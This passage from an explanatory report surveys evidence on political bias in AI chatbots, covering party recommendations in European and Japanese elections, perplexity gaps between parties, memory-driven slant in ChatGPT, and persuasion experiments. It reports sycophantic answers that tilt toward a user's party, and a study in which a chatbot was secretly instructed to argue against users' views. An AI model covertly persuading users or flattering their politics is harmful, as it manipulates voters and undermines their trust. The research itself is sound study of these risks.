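In other countries, models' recommendations are also concentrated on a few parties, but on different kinds of party. Before Denmark's 2026 election, researchers built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper questionnaire. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance to these voters disproportionately often. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, a large centre-right party, first. When the models answered political questions themselves, their answers were close to those of the Social Democrats and a green party, The Alternative, so a model's own answers are a poor guide to which parties it will recommend.

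In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) gave five models with web search 36,300 invented voter profiles during Japan's 2026 election. Changing a profile's policy views moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing its demographic details moved them by at most 7, so the models weren't guessing people's politics from their age or sex. But all five recommended the Communist Party to left-leaning voters, even though Japan has other left-wing parties.

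The most informative test used real voters. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their views on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, along with how much they cared about each issue. They compared its recommendations with a formula that uses political scientists' ratings of the parties:

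match = −sum of (importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter is at 9 out of 11 on restricting immigration, with an importance of 5, and at 4 on putting growth before the climate, with an importance of 2. A moderate party at 7 on immigration and 6 on growth scores −(5 × 2 + 2 × 2) = −14. A hardline party at 10 on both is closer to her on immigration but scores −(5 × 1 + 2 × 6) = −17. The formula therefore recommends the moderate party, while a model that matches voters to parties on immigration alone would recommend the hardline party.

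Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters, while the formula recommended it to about 19%. Most of the extra recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended Die Linke, on the far left, to 2% of voters instead of 5%, and recommended the centre-left SPD to most of the others whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. The sample's reported votes are a less useful comparison, because only 15% reported voting AfD when the party won 20.8% in the election, and because people choose parties for many reasons besides these issues.

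In Germany, the radical party gained on the right but the mainstream party gained on the left. The likelier explanation is that models use one familiar party to represent each side, since a general preference for extreme parties wouldn't explain the gain on the left. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training text, or that Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as softer on immigration than experts do.

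Advice that is unfair to some parties can still help voters. Just over half of the Germans would have moved closer to their own views by following Gemini, while about 12% would have moved further away. The average gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. These gains cover only three issues, and the formula isn't neutral. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that small design choices on Smartvote, a Swiss matching site, can substantially change its recommendations. Unlike with a model, though, anyone can inspect a published formula.

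Local parties may fare worse still. Before the March 2026 municipal elections, the Dutch authority warned that chatbots were ignoring them, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page. Some specialised AI voting aids in the same campaign listed parties that didn't exist, according to the interior ministry's briefing, Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026). The maker of keus.nl, one of these aids, took it offline and called it an experiment with too many flaws. The ministry said it had no legal means to ban or regulate such tools.

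### How well models predict each party's words

A party that gets plenty of mentions may still get poor service when a model has to process its own words. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this with *perplexity*, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P(text))

L is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and P is the probability the model gives the whole text. If a model gave every word a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8.

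They tested five open models before and after instruction tuning. For party manifestos in ten languages, they used a related measure that divides by the number of characters instead of word pieces. In each language, the party family that a model predicted best got 4 points and the worst got 0, so equal treatment would average 2. The averages across the five models were:

| Party family | Before tuning | After tuning |
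|---|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Conservative | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Socialist and other left | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The Portuguese results show how large the differences are, which points for rank do not. Llama 3.1 70B needed an average of 117 bits to encode a passage from the Socialist Party's manifestos and 141 for one from the far-right Chega, about 20% more. Each extra bit halves the probability the model assigns to the text. Chega's manifestos were the hardest for every model to predict.

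Lerner and Yvon also describe the radical-left Bloco de Esquerda as hard to predict and the Socialists as the easiest, but their figures only partly support this. In parliamentary speeches, the left-wing Livre and the conservative CDS were harder to predict than Bloco for every model. In manifestos, PAN, a small animal-rights party, was at least as easy to predict as the Socialists, so small parties aren't always at a disadvantage.

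Speeches in the European Parliament show the same pattern. The two largest groups were among the easiest to predict, and members outside any group were generally the hardest. But a small Eurosceptic group that included Britain's UKIP was nearly as easy to predict as the two largest, while the liberals, the third-largest group, were clearly harder.

High perplexity matters to users if it makes a model perform worse. Lerner and Yvon compared each group's perplexity with how well the models translated its speeches, using 420 pairs of languages. Groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. The rank correlations ran from −0.52 to −0.95 when the models had both the original sentence and its translation, and from −0.26 to −0.88 when they had only the translation. With just eight groups, a correlation has to reach about −0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only the Qwen models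 reached that level with the translation alone, so the link is plausible but not yet firm.

Instruction tuning hardly changed which groups were easy or hard to predict. The correlation between a model's perplexities before and after tuning was at least 0.97. In Gemma, tuning widened the gap in perplexity between the hardest and easiest groups from 24% to 37%. So tuning can move a model's policy answers well to the left without improving how it handles a nationalist's speech.

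### Unusual wording

These models must be reacting largely to unusual wording rather than to party itself. They received the texts without a party label, so a party could affect the result only through its vocabulary, style and subjects. Lerner and Yvon matched the manifestos and national speeches for length, because longer texts are easier to predict, but not for topic or style.

The objection doesn't remove the quality-of-service harm. If a model translates Harbour's speeches badly because the party's members use regional expressions, foreign readers still get a worse account of what they said. A speech recogniser that fails on a regional accent does similar harm. The objection is a stronger argument against the rule that a fair model gives every party equal perplexity. A party that recycles stock phrases would score better under that rule than one with new ideas. Comparing the quality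 of the translations is a better test of fairness.

A model with high perplexity on a party's manifesto isn't necessarily biased against that party. Nationalist parties' manifestos are the hardest for models to predict, yet Gemini over-recommended the AfD and the Dutch chatbots over-recommended the PVV. One possible explanation is that the training data contains a lot of text about these parties but less that sounds like them. A chatbot might then mention such a party often but describe its programme poorly.

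### What share of mentions would be fair

To say that a model mentions a party too little, we need a baseline for how often it should mention that party. Suppose ten parties are standing, and one of them, Harbour, won 4% of the vote last time but is now polling at 8%.

*Equal mention* would give Harbour 10% of the mentions. It protects new parties, but it gives a party with a few hundred supporters as much space as a governing party. The Dutch test used a version of this baseline by giving every party in parliament the same number of voter profiles.

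*Vote share* would give Harbour 4% of mentions, or 8% if based on polls. It is the natural baseline for someone who thinks small parties merit less mention, and it suits questions about who is likely to win. However, it tends to preserve the existing order, since voters can't choose a party they haven't heard of. If it is based on past results, a party standing for the first time would get no mentions. Press coverage has a similar weakness, because it reflects editors' taste for controversy.

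*Ballot presence* means that a chatbot names Harbour whenever a user asks who is standing in a district where it has a candidate. The chatbot could still describe the main contenders at length and give the others a line each. Even that answer could be long, as Dutch voters had 27 parties to choose from in 2025. This is the only baseline here that would make a list presented as complete accurate. It would also cover parties that tests of seated parties miss, such as 50PLUS, a pensioners' party that had no seats before the 2025 Dutch election and won two.

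The objection that small parties merit less mention therefore holds only for some questions. Harbour's size affects whether Marrow could become prime minister, but not whether she is on the ballot. It also hardly matters to which party best fits a voter's views, unless the voter wants to avoid wasting a vote.

Under German law, public bodies that provide facilities to parties, such as airtime for election broadcasts, may give larger parties more. But a party with a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party. A chatbot developer could adopt a similar minimum for general questions about an election, but would have to decide how to treat parties outside parliament.

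## Do the tests describe what users read?

Before anyone could require chatbots to give small parties a minimum share of mentions, they would have to find out what chatbots tell people. Most of the studies described so far can't show this directly. In these studies, researchers sent questions to a model through its *API*, the connection that lets one program use another. The model started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones and often had to pick from a fixed set of answers. A voter instead uses an app, which may remember where she works, search the web before answering and write several paragraphs.

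### Measurement in two steps

To measure a concept such as stereotyping, researchers first define it, then choose something observable to stand for it. If the concept is "portraying Harbour voters as more alike than they are", they could reasonably measure the gap between a chatbot's description of those voters and survey results. The number of rude words would be a poor measure, because a polite description can also make everyone sound the same.

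Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, clearly explained how they defined and measured representational harm, but their measurement was flawed. They defined the harm as a systematic association between marginalised groups and negative perceptions or stereotypes. To measure it, they compared how well 24 models, all now old, predicted harmful and harmless sentences about 13 such groups. A good model should have higher perplexity on the harmful sentences. The measurement was flawed because they divided each sentence's perplexity by its toxicity rating, from 1 (benign) to 5 (very harmful), before making the comparison.

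GPT-2's typical perplexity was about 39 on the harmful sentences and 32 on the harmless ones, so the harmful ones were harder for it to predict. But if a harmful sentence is rated 4 and a harmless one 1, dividing by the ratings turns these figures into about 10 and 32, and the comparison counts against the model. Every model scored below 0.5, the level that means no difference, for every group. Hosseini and colleagues call this far worse than ideal, but at least part of the shortfall comes from the division.

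The classic critique of such tests, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, 2021), lists faults in four stereotype benchmarks, or standard sets of test items. Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, check whether a model finds a stereotyped sentence more likely than a similar sentence without the stereotype. Some items contained no meaningful stereotype, and some pairs changed more than one thing at once. A political version might pair "Harbour voters hate soldiers" with "Green voters dislike the army's budget". A model's preference between the two could come from the party, the verb or the object, so it would be weak evidence of prejudice. Hosseini and colleagues note that the CrowS-Pairs team now advises against using the benchmark.

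### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires and forced choices | The question and the possible answers | What the model would write if it could answer freely or decline |
| Open descriptions | The request and the person described | Whether a harsh description reflects the person's record or an association |
| Name-swap tests | The evidence, since only the name changes | Which facts the model would have chosen itself |
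| Audits of real accounts | The question and the user, with the app's memory and web search in place | Which part of the app caused a difference |

Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe famous people, which is the closest any of the API studies comes to an ordinary request. In the name-swap tests, changing the name shifted models' judgements slightly, and such tests are the best way to find a cause. But the tester chooses to mention the undisclosed business ties, whereas a model answering a real user might mention them for one politician and not for another.

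### How far the wording moves a questionnaire

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised the use of political questionnaires to test language models. They used the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with 62 statements. The models' answers changed with small changes in wording and with the method used to force a choice, and changed again when the models could write freely.

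In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the same quiz to eight open models in 300 set-ups that varied the language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other factors. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format significantly affected the scores.

They also worked out the quiz's secret scoring by submitting 372 completed questionnaires to its website. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, which runs from −10 to 10. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on one of these statements shifts the score by 1.11 points on average. If a new wording caused this switch on three of them, the model's score would move by about 3.3 points, which is enough to change how a newspaper would describe the model.

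Random answers can look like a political position too. In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, random answers would produce economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A single random run could therefore look mildly left or right, while the average of many would look centrist. Debevc and colleagues warn that the smallest models may have scored near the center only because they were barely responding to the statements.

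A score near the center can also hide strong positions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that a single model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another.

The evidence on whether the order of options affects models' answers is mixed. In 2025, Jens Rupprecht, Georg Ahnert and Markus Strohmaier put questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, and all of them tended to favour the last option. But when *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* shuffled "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain" for 43 models, the answers were largely stable in all but the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. Questions with three short options may be less prone to this effect than long rating scales.

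Even a stable score would describe only the model's own stance on issues, not how it portrays Harbour.

### Forcing a model to choose

Before the 2026 midterms, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models through their APIs whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report. These preferences were weaker in districts that heavily favored the other party. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts (65%), and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones (85%).

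OpenAI objected that the forced-choice test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. It was largely right about outright recommendations, which an audit of real accounts found in 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote. But the test still has some value because it shows which option a model picks when it has to choose, and the same preference could affect what the model emphasises when it doesn't have to.

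### The API and the app

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their websites. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored as less biased than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but more biased on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

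The biggest gap was on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The test presents a personal dispute, then a version with the rights and wrongs reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the person asking both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API than on the website. If the same difference held for political questions, an API test would underestimate how readily the chatbot adopts a user's low opinion of Harbour.

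Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by giving the API models the companies' publicly available system prompts. The average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. They couldn't confirm that each website was running the same model as the API, so some of the gap may come from differences between models. The API also doesn't always make a model's maker look better in the same way. On personality questionnaires, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) found less hostility through the API than through the apps, although one might expect the apps to have stronger safeguards.

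Both routes also change over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update models without announcing it, so even a named model may change after it is tested. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes the LLM Election Observatory, an MIT dashboard that addresses this by tracking chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time. The dashboard doesn't account for differences between users, which is why Princeton researchers cite it as an audit that ignores how people use chatbots.

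### Different users, different answers

Even outside politics, the differences between test answers and the answers users receive are large. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste questions into their own accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, a model with no memory of a user included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% in the users' accounts. Asking a model without user memory the same question a hundred times may therefore precisely estimate an answer that few people receive.

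An easier approach is to simulate users. In an early example, *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs*, Lazovich told ChatGPT-3.5 a user's political affiliation before asking about public figures. The model tended to be more positive about those on the user's side. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT invented political personas through its memory and custom instructions.

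Tests with simulated users can exaggerate how much a model's answers vary from user to user. When Angelina Wang and colleagues gave models written profiles of users, the answers tended to vary more than they did for real people. A statement such as "I am a conservative" is also a much stronger signal of a user's politics than most real users give. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users, therefore checks whether the same pattern appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

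Real users may not know what a chatbot has remembered. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analyzes 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

### Princeton's audit of ChatGPT

The best evidence on what voters read comes from a Princeton study. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, before the midterms, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions through each participant's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. Participants told the researchers their party, but this was never passed on to ChatGPT.

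Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 acted as model judges and rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Since ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers subtracted its ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with different memory settings − average gap between answers with the same setting

If answers with different settings were 0.7 points apart on average and answers with the same setting 0.6 points apart, the memory effect would be 0.1 points.

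The Algorithms+Elections Project's audit, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), found roughly that, with an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news.

The average shift of 0.1 points is tiny, but some individual answers shifted much more. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer was rated 0 with memory off and −3 with memory on, and the answer with memory on recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs, turning memory on changed the rating from −1.5 to 0. That answer moved towards the Republican side, which shows that a shift towards the user's party can make an answer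 more balanced by the judges' scale.

Both of the outright recommendations came with memory on, but two cases are too few to show that memory makes them more likely.

The researchers found no substantial difference in the tone or sources of the answers, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. According to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026) in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, memory changed the form of the answers only a little, making them 3% shorter and slightly less likely to cite government websites. The researchers therefore inferred the role of emphasis partly by ruling out other explanations, though the inference is plausible.

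These results are preliminary and come from people who agreed to install an extension and could hide parts of their answers. They may understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The audit measured slant rather than stereotyping.

A test that looks only for negative adjectives would miss some differences in framing. Suppose two users ask where Marrow stands on public transport. One answer opens with her vote to cut rail fares and ends with what the cut cost. The other opens with the cost, adds that a rail union donated to Harbour, and mentions the lower fares only in its last line. Both are polite and accurate, and a count of hostile words would score them the same. To tell them apart, a test would have to record which facts appear, in what order and at what length.

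### Can models judge other models?

Princeton needed model judges because no small team could rate thousands of long answers in a few weeks. But a judge may share the associations it is supposed to detect. If models have learned to connect Harbour with extremism, a judge may classify "the hardline Harbour Party" as plain description. Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2023 that automatic classifiers were prone to the social biases they were measuring, and the name-swap results are a reason to worry about politics in particular.

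Using judges from two companies helps if their biases differ, but much less if both were trained on the same newspapers, because they could agree and both be wrong. Princeton also showed the judges all four answers to a question in random order, without saying which ones used memory, so that a judge couldn't rate an answer as slanted just because it was labeled as using memory.

The most useful protection in the Princeton audit is the comparison itself. Suppose a judge rates every answer b points too favourable to Republicans. The error disappears when the researchers subtract one rating from another:

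(slant with memory + b) − (slant without memory + b) = slant with memory − slant without memory

So the estimate of the memory effect is more trustworthy than any single rating. A judge that rates some subjects more harshly than others could still distort the estimate, since memory may change which subjects an answer covers.

Human checks can help, but how much depends on the task. Jennifer Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 automatically graded answers by hand and agreed with 98.7% of the grades, but most of the questions had a known answer. In Fisher and colleagues' check on political answers, agreement was only 75%. People have political associations too, so a panel rating portrayals of Harbour should include both supporters and opponents of Harbour.

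Some features can be measured without a judge. Princeton recorded each answer's length, its sources and which candidate it named first. A tester who doubts a judge could also swap the party names in an answer and have it rated again. If the rating changes, some of the measured bias comes from the judge.

### The sources chatbots cite

A test that switches off web search will miss anything a chatbot finds by searching the web. Less than two weeks before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat Sean McCann with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and cited a website called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet but had published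 only 16 stories, all about McCann.

It is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a group of 37 sites that support mostly Democrats, according to the security firm VisionHeight. NPR couldn't establish who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement. Google's products avoided promoting the sites, as Huo notes, so chatbot companies can take steps to avoid this.

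The portrayal of McCann was flattering and may even have been accurate. The problem was that an undisclosed promoter had chosen what it emphasized. Work on the model's own associations could not have prevented this.

False accusations can get into AI answers the same way. On 20 October, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had links to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

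A source without a partisan purpose can also have a large influence. The Ballot Brief is a small website whose founder used AI agents to compile profiles of candidates. The *Washington Post* found that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). If the Ballot Brief described a candidate badly, the description could reach many voters through several chatbots, which would then appear to confirm each other.

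Sources may also help explain Convovo's results. Grok's searches turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, according to Bot Mutiny. But this doesn't show that the sources caused Grok's preference for Republicans. A model that writes its own search queries may find conservative pages because its queries were already slanted toward them. Testers could separate the two explanations by giving Grok and GPT the same pages and repeating the questions.

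### What a sound test would need

A test of whether a chatbot stereotypes Harbour voters should start with a precise claim, such as "it portrays them as more alike than surveys show". It then needs to compare the chatbot's descriptions with a recent survey of those voters, and do the same for other parties' voters. Without the other parties, a chatbot that exaggerates about all voters would seem biased against Harbour's.

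Testers should ask questions like those people type, word each one several ways, and repeat it enough times to measure ordinary variation. They should collect the answers that users with different politics get in the app, with memory and web search on. They should record what each answer leaves out, what it puts first, and which adjectives it uses, along with the date and the cited pages. If a difference appears, they can return to the API and change one thing at a time, such as the party's name or the sources, to find the cause.

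Doing all of this in the app would be very slow. Jennifer Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the companies. At that rate, Debevc and colleagues' 300 set-ups of a 62-statement quiz, 18,600 questions in all, would take more than 15 days for one model. Some companies' terms of service may also forbid automated use of their websites. A realistic plan is to search widely through the API, then check the most worrying results on a smaller number of real accounts.

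Angelina Wang and colleagues ask the companies to give researchers anonymised or realistic synthetic user profiles and to explain how personalisation works. Testers could then see how a chatbot describes Marrow to a Harbour supporter and to an opponent, without reading anyone's private conversations.

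## Do these portrayals change what people believe and say?

People may or may not believe what a chatbot tells them about Marrow. A portrayal could affect public debate in three ways. A voter might read an answer and think worse of her. A campaigner or journalist might use a model to draft a leaflet or news story, which would carry the model's portrayal of her to people who never use a chatbot. And model-written text might spread across the web, where a developer collects it to train the next model.

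Researchers have run many experiments on people who read a chatbot's answers and several on people who write with a model's help. They have studied the training route mainly by training models on other models' output, without involving voters.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Surveys from 2026 put the share of Americans who use chatbots for political information anywhere from 8% to about 44%. The low figure, roughly 20 million people, comes from Pew's October survey of 5,273 adults and covers only information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The high figure comes from Verasight's April survey of 1,000 adults, *Views on AI in elections* (2026). About 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do so at least occasionally.

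Much of the difference comes from the survey questions. Someone who asked a chatbot about tariffs in March has used it for politics, but perhaps not for the elections. Some surveys ask about plans instead of behaviour. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May expected to use chatbots for political information.

Survey results also depend on the answer options. In August 2025, Pew Research Center asked how often people got news from chatbots, and 25% chose "often", "sometimes" or "rarely". In February 2026 it asked for a yes or no, and only 13% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*), although chatbot use had been growing. People who rarely do something may well answer no when "rarely" isn't an option. The 13% is also a share of all adults. Among chatbot users the figure is 27%, and a headline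 could fairly quote either number.

People may also get political information from AI without thinking of it as using a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

Conversation records give much lower figures than surveys do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. Of these, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. These figures are compatible with the surveys, because someone who asks about the election in one of 200 conversations counts fully in a survey, even though only 0.5% of that person's conversations are about the election. Claude's users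 may also be unusual, since only 6% of American adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

### Why it matters what people think of a party's voters

Americans already have a badly distorted picture of who supports each party. In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked people what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party:

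| Group | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are Black | 42% | 24% |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39% | 11% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 6% |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 29% | 9% |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 42% | 34% |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40% | 36% |
| Republicans who are 65 or older | 39% | 21% |
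| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38% | 2% |

People were most wrong about the share of Republicans who are rich, guessing about 17 times the true figure. Ahler and Sood tested whether the errors came from a general tendency to overestimate small groups or from people giving insulting answers on purpose, and concluded that neither accounts for them. Supporters of both parties made these errors, but they were further off about the other party than about their own.

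People who overestimated more also tended to dislike the other party more and to think its supporters more extreme. Stereotypes could cause dislike, or people could readily believe odd things about a party they already dislike. So Ahler and Sood ran an experiment, telling some participants the other party's true make-up. Those participants then saw its supporters as less extreme and felt less socially distant from them.

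The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about a party's make-up affect how people see its supporters. But another inaccurate portrayal may not do as much harm as a correction does good, because someone who already thinks 38% of Republicans are rich may learn nothing new when a chatbot says "Republicans are rich".

Sympathetic portrayals can reduce hostility as well. In *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024), Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments on 32,059 Americans. Treatments that showed likeable, relatable supporters of the other party were among the most effective at reducing dislike of that party.

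### Conversations with slanted models

*Hidden Persuaders* (2024), by Yujin Potter and colleagues, comes closest to testing how models portray leaders. Before the 2024 presidential election, 935 registered voters each had a five-exchange conversation about Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, but Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and about a fifth of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him. Potter and colleagues compared the same people before and after the conversation, so they couldn't separate the effect of the models' slant from the effect of thinking about the candidates. The models are also very old now, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

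*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-controlled experiment on 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. Hidden instructions made GPT-3.5 liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants discussed little-known topics with it, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. On topics that conservatives usually support, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who talked to the conservative model as for those who talked to the neutral one. The liberal model likewise moved Republicans to the left.

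The same people also acted as a mayor and divided a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't.

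About 81% of participants began discussing a topic by asking what it was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion. So slant can influence people who think they are just looking something up. But few participants knew much about covenant marriage beforehand, whereas many voters already have firm opinions of party leaders.

Models' default slant seems to influence people much less than instructions to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which 1,523 Americans discussed policies on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models for three minutes each. The researchers chose models whose measured positions on a topic were especially liberal or conservative. When a model had no instruction to take a side, the estimated effect on participants' positions was −0.2 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Telling the models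 to argue for a side increased the effect by 10.6 points.

That result is hard to reconcile with the shift towards Biden that Potter and colleagues found. The later experiment included a group who didn't talk to a model, so it is better evidence of how much a slanted model can change people's views in a few minutes. But it tested views on policy, and a model that has little effect on someone's view of taxes might still affect what they think of Marrow.

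### When the model is trying to persuade

Language models are now very good at persuading people when given that task. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems and people argued for positions on British political issues in typed conversations that usually lasted about 14 minutes. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

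The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can deliver. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Other experiments support this. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In another experiment, described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes with an AI moved support for American presidential candidates by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

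If persuasion depends on the amount of information, a passing description of Harbour voters as "hardline" should have little effect, because it contains hardly any. This is a guess, though, because a short label can also influence readers by reminding them of something they already believe, and an experiment on arguments wouldn't detect that.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

These experiments all put people into a political conversation, but Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, image generation and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the chatbot, 3,160 of them took part in the experiment.

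One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and after eight weeks some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of covert argument moved them by 0.034. On a question about supporting payments of $1,500 a month, those effects correspond to 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on that question could be zero.

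One reason for the small effect is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the chatbot, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Since receiving the secret instructions increased the share of people who had a persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, the effect on those it reached can be estimated as:

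effect on people reached = effect on the whole group / increase in share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains just part of the difference. The covert arguments were also shorter. Sentences naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Repetition did not seem to help much either. People whose usual subjects gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

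The study is the best evidence against assuming that large effects in short experiments will appear in everyday life. It also suggests that users can detect a slant. The group that used the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased and was a little less willing to recommend it.

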